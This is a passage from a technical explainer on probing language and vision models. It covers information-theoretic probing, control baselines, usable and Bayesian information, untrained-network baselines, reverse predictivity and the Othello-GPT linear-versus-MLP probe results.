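where p(t) is the share of words that have label t. It is the average number of bits an ideal code needs for a label when the receiver knows only these shares. Sixteen equally common parts of speech would have an entropy of 4 bits. In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, the 16 labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits, because some are much more common than others.

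The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average entropy that remains for someone who also knows the representation R. The mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a researcher trains a probe and uses its probabilities q instead. The probe's cross-entropy on new words is

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits per label that the probe uses because q differs from the true p. It is never negative, so

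I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

A weak probe has a large divergence and therefore understates the information. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so that H(T) is 1 bit, and that every vector makes one of the two labels 95 per cent likely. The remaining entropy is 0.29 bits and the true information is 0.71. A cautious probe that gives the likelier label a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy of

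0.95 × 0.515 + 0.05 × 1.737 = 0.58 bits

so the estimate is 0.42 bits. A probe that gives it 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.31 and an estimate of 0.69. Both are right 95 per cent of the time, but the better one comes much closer to the true value.

The bound concerns the expected loss on new data, which a researcher can only estimate from a finite test set.

### The reply to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. No probe can predict new labels better, on average, than the information in the vectors allows. If a probe identifies the word "table" from its vector and has learned that "table" is a noun, the vector contained information about the label.

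They also question why researchers should penalise memorisation. Knowing a language includes having memorised its words, so a criterion that favours probes that memorise poorly leaves out part of that knowledge. They add that control tasks do not resemble language, because an ambiguous word such as "love" always has the same label in them.

Hewitt and Liang found that MLP probes often mistook names such as "Systems" for plurals. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more accurate probes make fewer mistakes overall, so simple probes mislead researchers more often. This argument is weak for parts of speech on ELMo, where linear probes and MLPs were almost equally accurate, and stronger for dependency edges, where MLPs were clearly more accurate.

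Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. If a model's vectors identify every word, they carry most of the information about which words are nouns, even if they do not separate nouns from verbs. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the model groups words by part of speech, which mutual information does not measure.

### Why the amount of information cannot distinguish models

The data-processing inequality states that applying a function to data cannot add information. For a sentence S and any function f,

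I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. Applying the inequality to that reverse step shows that the vectors also contain no less information about the label than the sentence does, so the two amounts are equal.

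Pimentel and colleagues therefore assume that every word in every sentence gets a unique vector. They reason that two words are extremely unlikely to share a vector because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that several operations inside language models can give the same output for different inputs, so the models are not strictly invertible, but it treats them as invertible for a restricted set of inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) also claims uniqueness in its title.

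Under this assumption, a good language model and a bad one both carry all the information about grammar that is in the text, so a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but did not define ease of extraction themselves.

### Control functions and the experiment

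Pimentel and colleagues wanted a baseline that keeps the real labels. A control task replaces the labels and keeps the vectors, whereas their control function c keeps the labels and replaces the vectors. It identifies the word from its BERT vector and looks up another vector that is the same in every sentence. They call the difference in information the gain:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

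The data-processing inequality implies that the true gain cannot be negative. With perfect probes, the gain is the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself.

To estimate the gain, the researchers trained separate probes on BERT's vectors and on baseline word vectors, then took the difference between their cross-entropies. One baseline, fastText, uses word vectors pretrained on text in each language. The other, "one-hot", gives each word a random vector that is adjusted as the probe trains. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy, and measured its cross-entropy on the test set.

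The labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of a word and its parent and predicted their relation, such as subject or object. The table gives the number of training words for parts of speech, and all other figures are in bits.

| Language | Training words | Parts of speech: H(T) | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Gain | Dependency labels: gain |
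|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
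| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

On parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues infer that most words have an unambiguous part of speech, which makes the task a poor test of a model that reads whole sentences. BERT did better in every language on dependency labels, but by at most 12 per cent, an improvement the researchers call modest.

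That percentage looks small because it is the gain divided by the entropy of the labels. On English dependency labels, the fastText probe leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and the BERT probe leaves 0.45, less than half as much. Accuracy rises from 78 per cent with fastText to 91 per cent with BERT.

### Overfitting in the estimates

The negative gains can't be correct. In Turkish, the fastText probe has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors carry at least as much information as the word alone, so the best possible probe on BERT would have a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits or less, apart from sampling error in the test set. The actual BERT probe has 0.36 bits, which is at least 0.13 bits too high. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training set. The fastText vectors place words with similar uses near each other, so a probe can learn the labels from fewer examples.

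Training size does not fully explain the differences in gain, however. Marathi has the fewest training words but a positive gain, while Finnish has more than 160,000 training words and a negative gain.

A high-capacity probe can become overconfident, which raises its cross-entropy. In the noun and verb example, a probe that gives the more likely label a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.9 is still right 95 per cent of the time, but its cross-entropy rises to 0.50 bits and its estimate of the information falls from 0.69 to 0.50 bits. At a probability of 0.9999999, the estimate is −0.16 bits. Large probes tend towards such probabilities when they can separate their training data. The bound is tightest for the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on new data, which is not necessarily the largest, although Pimentel and colleagues put their advice under the heading "Bigger Probes are Better". They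 found their probe by varying size and dropout, which limits capacity where needed.

The one-hot baseline suggests that the errors are larger than the gains. If no two words share a fastText vector, both baselines identify the word exactly, so BERT's gain over each would be the same with perfect probes. In Turkish, the measured gain is 0.52 bits over one-hot and −0.13 bits over fastText. In every language, the part-of-speech results for the two baselines differ by more than those for BERT and fastText. One reason is that the one-hot probe has no basis for classifying words that did not occur in training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a word's context adds to information about its part of speech.

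### Are control functions and control tasks equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two kinds of control amount to the same thing. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, they derive

control cross-entropy − real cross-entropy = I(T; R) − error

where the error is the difference between the probe's divergence on the real task and on the control task, plus a constant. The error of a control function has nearly the same form, so they expect both criteria to select the same probes.

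Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, which is why their MLPs could predict most of them on held-out text. It also assumes that the control function removes all information about the real label, but the control functions in the eleven-language experiment preserve the word's identity. The equivalence therefore holds for idealised controls that neither group used.

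Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the criteria on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using over 10,000 probe settings. The rank correlations between selectivity and gain were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single control correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations this close to zero are poor evidence that either criterion can replace the other.

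The two criteria agreed more on general patterns. Under both, stopping before 24,000 training steps could make probes worse, a weight decay of 0.01 was better than a larger one, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than linear ones. The largest probes were not the best under either criterion.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A few months after the eleven-language study, some of the same researchers considered probe complexity again in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that maximising accuracy alone reveals only what the sentence contains. They added that minimising complexity alone is no better, because the simplest probes do best with one-hot vectors, which directly encode the word's identity.

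They proposed training many probes and keeping those that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels of individual words and measured accuracy on the shuffled training set, which, unlike held-out accuracy, measures capacity.

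The area under the resulting curve, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, summarises each representation. Suppose one probe has a complexity of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.6, and another has 0.7 and 0.8, with complexity limited to 1. The area is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48

A representation gets a large area if simple probes already do well on it. The table gives the areas for MLPs, with complexity measured using shuffled labels. Parsing is much like Hewitt and Liang's dependency-edge task.

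| Language | Parts of speech: BERT / fastText | Parsing: BERT / fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

The two representations perform similarly on parts of speech, but BERT does clearly better on parsing in every language except Marathi. A lookup table that gives each word its most common label gets 86 per cent of English parts of speech right, so context can help only a little on that task. These figures support the researchers' recommendation to use harder tasks.

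Their argument that one-hot vectors allow simpler probes is weaker than it looks. In the experiments, training adjusted the one-hot vectors along with the probe, but the nuclear-norm penalty applied only to the weight matrix. The probe could therefore store part of what it learned in the word vectors without increasing its measured complexity. The nuclear norm also depends on scale, since doubling every vector halves the size of the weights a probe needs.

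Strictly limiting a probe's capacity can rule out some explanations of a high score. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds the accuracy a probe could reach if the probed model had no information about the labels. For example, a probe whose weights store 10,000 bits could label at most about 56 per cent of a million random binary labels correctly. But the bound assumes that the labels cannot be compressed, and part-of-speech labels can be, because a short table of common words covers much of the text. A probe can store such a table and apply it to vectors that only identify the word.

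### Information relative to a family of probes

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information so that it depends on who is extracting it. Their example is an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. For a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, they define

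usable information = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in the family V can reach with the representation, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose two independent features are each present half the time, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is present. The best linear probe assigns each label a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. For an MLP it is 1 bit. If a later layer computes the label as a separate coordinate, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information stays the same. The data-processing inequality does not apply to usable information, so two lossless models can have different amounts of it.

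On this definition, a linear probe no longer underestimates mutual information, because it measures a different quantity, but it can still misestimate that quantity. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from N examples, and this bound depends on how well the family can fit random signs. They warn that a complex family may overfit and a very simple one may miss the relationship. An unpenalised linear probe would fit shuffled labels on Frank's 48 prompts perfectly, so the training data would give an estimate of one bit when the true value is zero.

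Usable information also offers a remedy for negative gains. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with the representation:

H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

The probe with both inputs can ignore R, so with enough data it should do no worse than the probe with only B. This comparison also no longer penalizes a representation for discarding word identity, because the baseline supplies it. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), this method found more information beyond the word embeddings in the deeper layers of ELMo and RoBERTa (a model similar to BERT) than separate comparisons had suggested.

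The researcher still has to choose V. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) bases the choice on how much information a model could extract from the representations, but this gives only an upper limit on what the model does extract. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which concerns causal abstraction. This method tests whether a network implements an algorithm by mapping the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently powerful maps can match any network to any algorithm, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

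### Information after a given number of examples

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limited the training data instead of the probe. Their Bayesian mutual information is the difference between two cross-entropies on new data, after a learner has seen N labelled examples:

H(T | N examples) − H(T | R, N examples)

The learner predicts the label from label frequencies in the first term and from the representation in the second. With no examples the value is 0, because both predictions start uniform in the experiments. As N grows, the value approaches the usable information for the learner's family of probes. How quickly it rises measures how easy the information is to extract. Description length, by contrast, keeps increasing with dataset size.

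This kind of information can be negative. Suppose two binary variables are independent and evenly split, but a learner starts with the belief that they match two times in three. Without the other variable the learner needs 1 bit to encode each value. With it, the average is

0.5 × 0.585 + 0.5 × 1.585 = 1.085 bits

so the information is −0.085 bits, although the mutual information is 0. A false pattern learned from a few examples has the same effect.

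Pimentel and Cotterell measured learning curves in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 training sizes from one example to the full dataset. For English dependency labels, the vectors of BERT and similar models gave negative information with few examples, while fastText's gave positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute this to overfitting, because the vectors have many dimensions and the prior on the probe's weights was weak. The prior was normal with a standard deviation of 10, which is equivalent to adding a ridge penalty of w²/200 for each weight w to the total training loss. With more English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave the most information.

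The depth of the dip depends on the probe as well as the vectors. A fully Bayesian learner would average its predictions over all plausible weights, which makes them less confident when data are scarce. Pimentel and Cotterell used only the single most probable set of weights, so their probes could be more overconfident than a fully Bayesian learner. They also used the same randomly chosen architecture for every representation at a given training size. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) instead picks, for each representation, the probe that gives the observed labels the highest probability, averaged over the probe's prior. Different representations did best with different architectures and settings, so using a single configuration for all of them can favour one.

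## Untrained networks that probe as well as trained ones

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one but random weights, so a probe's success on it cannot come from anything the network learned. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found that probes on an untrained recurrent network scored within a few points of probes on trained ones when they had plenty of labelled data, but did far worse when they had little.

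The trained and untrained networks all had two recurrent layers. Some had learned to translate English into German, and others to predict the next word, the neighbouring sentences or the input sentence itself. In the untrained network, the word vectors and all the weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units that predicted either the part of speech or the supertag of words in the Penn Treebank. There are 45 part-of-speech labels and 1,327 supertags. A supertag also specifies which phrases a word can combine with, and it depends more on the rest of the sentence.

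Zhang and Bowman trained each probe on all of the about 40,000 training sentences, on 10 per cent of them, and on 1 per cent. The table gives accuracies as percentages. The baseline assigns each word its most common label in the probe's training data, and the language model is the bidirectional one trained on 63 million sentences.

| Labels and share of training sentences | Baseline | Untrained, word vectors | Untrained, first layer | Language model, first layer |
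|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network improves on the baseline by more than half as much as the language model does on both tasks. With 1 per cent of the data, it scores below the baseline on both, while the language model loses only 1.9 points on parts of speech.

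Changing the amount of probe data can reverse the ranking of two networks. A language model that reads only from left to right scored 84.5 per cent on supertags with all the data, slightly below the untrained network, which reads in both directions. With 1 per cent of the data, the language model scored 76.2 per cent and the untrained network scored 60.9 per cent. A researcher who used only the full dataset would conclude that the language model encoded less about syntax than the untrained network.

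### How random weights preserve the words

Zhang and Bowman suggested that the probe recovers the neighbouring words from the untrained network's state and memorises which label goes with which combination of words. A simplified network shows how this could work. Suppose every word has a random vector of length 1 with 1,000 coordinates, and a layer adds half of the previous word's vector to the current one:

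h = e(current) + ½ e(previous)

Two random vectors of this size are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about ±0.03. The dot product of h with e(walk) is therefore close to 1 if the current word is "walk" and close to 0 otherwise. The dot product with e(to) − e(the) is about ½ for "to walk" and −½ for "the walk", so even a linear probe can label "walk" as a verb in the first phrase and a noun in the second. A real recurrent layer mixes words in a more complicated way, but they can still be recovered.

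The probe has to learn these associations word by word. If "stroll" is missing from its training data, e(stroll) is nearly at right angles to every vector in that data, and the probe can use only the neighbouring words. A trained language model gives "stroll" a vector similar to that of "walk", so what the probe learned about one also applies to the other. This explains why the untrained network needs so many more labels. It may also explain why the network's first layer did worse on parts of speech than its word vectors alone when the probe had 1 per cent of the data. The neighbours' vectors act as noise until the probe has enough examples to learn how to use them.

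To test their explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions from the current word, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes recovered neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network than from any trained one. Probes that relied only on the identities of nearby words should therefore have done worse at syntax on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Probes on the language model did better, so its states must contain something more useful for syntax. This comparison does not measure how much of any one score came from memorised combinations.

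On parts of speech, the untrained network's first layer scored 93.7 per cent and its second 90.5. Several studies had found the same order in ELMo. A lower layer can therefore score higher because of the architecture, even if the network has not learned to store parts of speech there.

### Choosing what to randomise

Comparing a trained network with a fully random one measures the effect of all the training together. Voita and Titov instead kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the weights above them, so their comparison measured what training those weights added to the word vectors.

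Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, also kept pretrained word vectors, combined them into sentence vectors using random weights, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Across ten tasks, such as judging film reviews and classifying questions, the best random method for each task averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. However, SkipThought used older word vectors.

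The random methods did best on tasks that depended on recognising particular words. One method multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results. A classifier using its sentence vectors could tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for InferSent and 79.9 per cent for SkipThought. The same method was at chance in detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, a task on which SkipThought scored 69.4 per cent.

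Scores also mostly rose as Wieting and Kiela increased the vector size from 512 to 24,576 dimensions, though on two tasks the classifier probably began to overfit. They recommend a random baseline with as many dimensions as the trained encoder. On question types, the pooled word vectors alone, which have 300 dimensions, scored 81.5 per cent, while the random projection to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8.

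Some experiments adjust part of the probed model along with the probe, and the baseline must then adjust the same part. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studies whether models represent who did what to whom. Its main probe retrains the word embeddings, and this retraining could account for part of the score. The random baseline therefore retrains them too, so the two differ only in whether the frozen weights are pretrained or random. The study calls the ability "emergent" from pretraining only if the pretrained weights beat this baseline, and it supports the comparison with probes that leave the embeddings unchanged.

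*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating comparisons between trained and untrained networks as formal hypothesis tests. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. In the paper's equivalent example, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The analogy is imperfect because the salmon had no information about the photographs, whereas a random BERT receives the words of the review and passes them on in scrambled form. The probe can therefore genuinely predict sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had computed it.

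A significance test shows whether training made a difference, but not whether the difference is large. Probes on Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks, which had different random weights, scored 93.7 and 93.8 per cent on parts of speech. The probe on the trained language model scored about 3 points higher. That lead is far larger than the gap between the two untrained networks, but probes on the untrained networks still reached most of the trained model's accuracy.

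### Why a linear probe succeeds on wide random features

Zhang and Bowman used MLP probes, which Hewitt and Liang had found prone to memorisation. A linear probe can still memorise, because a wide random network can supply the flexibility that the probe lacks. An MLP probe with a fixed, random hidden layer and a trained output layer is a linear probe on random features of its input. A linear probe on an untrained network has the same form, except that the hidden layer belongs to the probed network.

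Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a version of a classical result about random features. Suppose k hidden variables, such as the positions of objects in an image, are sufficiently smooth functions of the input. Then, with enough random features, there is almost certainly a linear readout that recovers all of them to any desired accuracy. For a total mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

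number of features ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

K is the largest value a feature can take, and R measures how complicated the variables are as functions of the input. If there are two variables, K = R = 1, and ε = δ = 0.05, then 800 features are enough.

The proof writes each variable as an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A network's d random features are a sample of these, and the sample average approximates the full one with an expected squared error proportional to 1/d. The result shows that a good readout exists, but not that a probe can find it from a few labels. The readout also works on new inputs, whereas the probe trained on Frank's 48 prompts fitted the training labels because there were so few of them.

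The researchers then simulated a case with two hidden variables, drawn uniformly from a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions turned them into an input, and a network with one hidden layer turned that input into between 4 and 1,024 features. They fitted linear probes to 8,000 examples and measured R², the share of the variance explained, on 2,000 more. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction. With random weights, R² was close to 1 once the network had about 100 features. This is a favourable case, because the input depends only on the two variables and the cosines are already random features of them.

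A linear probe's capacity therefore depends on the width of the representation as well as the form of the probe. When a linear probe scores highly on a vector with thousands of coordinates, the network may represent the property along its own direction, or it may compute so many features of its input that a weighted sum of them happens to match the property.

### Reverse predictivity

To distinguish these cases, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction. An ordinary probe predicts the properties z from the representation f. Their reverse probe predicts f from z, also linearly, and they calculate

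reverse R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting f) / (total variance of f)

The reverse R² is the share of the representation's variance that the properties explain. Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and two of them are the properties themselves. An ordinary probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 0.02.

The largest possible reverse R² depends on the representation. If z consists of r independent numbers, a linear function of z can vary along at most r dimensions of f, so the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of f's variance in its r leading principal components. The table gives the values for the simulation at a width of 1,024.

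| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Trained to report the variables | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The weight decay in the last row applies to the network and its readout during the network's training, not to a probe fitted afterwards. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that it penalises reading weak signals. If a variable lies along a direction with little variance, the readout needs a large weight to recover it, so weight decay favours networks that store the variable along a direction with more variance.

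They also divide the reverse R² by its upper limit to compare networks with different distributions of variance. In the simulation, this makes the random network look much better. Its reverse R² of about 0.2 is roughly 80 per cent of the maximum, because its few strong directions are largely linear in the two variables.

Two other tests accompany reverse predictivity. Spectral concentration measures how close the r strongest directions of f are to being linear functions of the properties, regardless of how much variance those directions carry. It reached 0.71 for the random network at a width of 1,024, so it separated random from trained networks less clearly than at smaller widths. The second test applies an ordinary probe to inputs outside the range of its training data, and the random network also scored closer to the trained ones on this test at large widths.

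### Trained and untrained vision transformers

To test real models, the researchers generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West, using the same layouts for both. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the probes predict their positions, which are 12 numbers in total. The probed models are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and ResNet-50, an older kind of image network. The table gives the results for trained and untrained versions of five of these models, averaged over the two styles.

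| Model and vector size | Ordinary R²: trained / untrained | Reverse R²: trained / untrained | Share of upper limit: trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small, 384 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3 base, 768 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3 large, 1,024 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| CLIP, 768 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
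| ResNet-50, 2,048 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 |

The ordinary R² of untrained DINOv3 rises with its vector size, as the theory of random features implies. Other factors also matter, since untrained CLIP scores much lower than untrained DINOv3 with the same number of coordinates. Untrained ResNet-50 scores slightly higher than the trained version. Among the transformers, training makes a larger relative difference to the reverse R² than to the ordinary R². As trained DINOv3 gets larger, the positions can be predicted from it slightly better but account for a smaller share of its variance, presumably because it also represents many other things.

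The ridge penalty had a large effect on the untrained baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues first fixed the penalty at 1 and found an ordinary R² of 0.88 for trained DINOv3 base and 0.33 for the untrained version. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the scores rose to 0.91 and 0.66, and the gap fell from 0.55 to 0.25. The untrained models' activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the trained models', so the fixed penalty shrank their probes' weights much more. This made the baseline underfit and exaggerated what training had contributed.

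The raw pixels are an even stronger baseline. A linear probe on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than any of the networks. The pixels' reverse R² was 0.166, or 0.42 of its upper limit, a larger share than trained DINOv3 base's. So on these scenes, scoring higher than an untrained transformer doesn't show that training made positions more prominent than they already were in the image.

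Transfer between the two styles gives better evidence of learning. The researchers trained probes on one style, tested them on the other, and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions. The correlation averaged 0.46 for trained DINOv3 base and 0.10 for the untrained version. But for CLIP it averaged 0.34 trained and 0.31 untrained, and for ResNet-50 the untrained network transferred better.

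The gap in reverse predictivity between trained and untrained networks was clearer on photographs. On 20,000 pictures of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling, trained DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the upper limit, while untrained versions reached 0.07 to 0.11.

### What a low or high reverse score can mean

A low reverse R² does not show that a network lacks a property or stores it badly. Suppose a network represents a colour's hue, a number z between 0 and 1, as a point on a circle:

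f = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz)

This representation contains the hue exactly and nothing else. But if all hues are equally common, a linear function of z explains only 30 per cent of the representation's variance, because a straight line fits a circle poorly. An ordinary linear probe also does badly, with an R² of 0.61. The measure also gives little weight to properties that a network stores along low-variance directions or that appear in only a few inputs, even if the network depends on them.

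A high reverse R² can come from simple images. Each image in the dSprites dataset shows one white shape on a black background, with labels for properties such as the shape's size and position. On this dataset, untrained DINOv3 base had a reverse R² of 0.61, compared with 0.09 for the trained version. The trained version still did better on the ordinary score, with 0.42 compared with 0.16. The untrained network's activations varied along only about two directions, and most of that variation was linear in the labelled properties. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore describe their tests as necessary conditions only. A low score shows that the chosen properties do not linearly dominate the representation, but a high score does not show that the network has learned them.

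The result also depends on how the researcher codes the properties. Kutluozen and colleagues tried three codings on six combinations of transformer and dataset. For example, they represented an angle by one number or by its sine and cosine. In two of the six combinations, the coding determined whether the trained or the untrained network had the higher reverse R².

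## When a linear probe finds nothing: board positions in an Othello model

Whether a linear probe finds a property can depend on how the researcher codes it. The best-known case is from Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves and used probes to test whether it represented the state of the board.

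Othello-GPT has eight layers and 512-dimensional vectors. Its input is only the names of squares, such as A4 or H6, and it learned to predict the next one. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the training games included only three of the four possible opening moves.

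### Linear and MLP probes on black and white

The probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe has 512 × 3 = 1,536 weights per square. An MLP with H hidden units has 512H + 3H, so it has more weights than the linear probe if it has three or more hidden units. Li and colleagues trained the probes on a random 80 per cent of the examples and measured errors on the rest. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight layers.

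| Probed network | Linear probe: errors (%) | MLP probe: errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

These differences are not due to random seeds, since the standard deviations over 100 repetitions were at most 0.1 points. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47 per cent. A probe that could tell occupied squares from empty ones but guessed the colour would be wrong on half the occupied squares, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probes on the championship model had almost exactly this error rate, and those on the other trained model did only slightly better. The probes evidently detected which squares were occupied but very little about the colour of the discs.

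Li and colleagues concluded that the model had no simple linear representation of the board. Two results gave them good reason to trust the MLP probe. First, it did hardly better than the linear probe on the untrained network, so it could not recover the board from just any vector that preserved some of the moves. Second, they adjusted the model's activations until the MLP probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The model was therefore using information that the MLP probe could recover but the linear probe could not.

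### Colour as an exclusive-or

A linear probe can miss the colour of a disc even when the model represents everything needed to work it out. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, m and p. The coordinate m is 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and p is 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black if the product mp is 1 and white if it is −1.

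| Whose turn | Owner of the disc | m | p | m × p | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Player to move | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

This is an exclusive-or: a disc is white when exactly one of m and p is −1. The four cases are the corners of a square, with each colour on a pair of opposite corners. A linear probe computes the score

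w₁m + w₂p + b

and answers "black" if the score is positive. Adding the scores of the two black cases gives 2b, because the other terms cancel. Adding the scores of the two white cases also gives 2b. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible.

A line can still put three of the four corners on the correct side. But if the cases are equally common, neither m nor p is correlated with the colour, so a fully trained linear probe gives each colour a probability of one half. More training data or a weaker ridge penalty would not change this.

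An MLP needs only two hidden units. With g as the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the score

g(m + p) + g(−m − p) − 1

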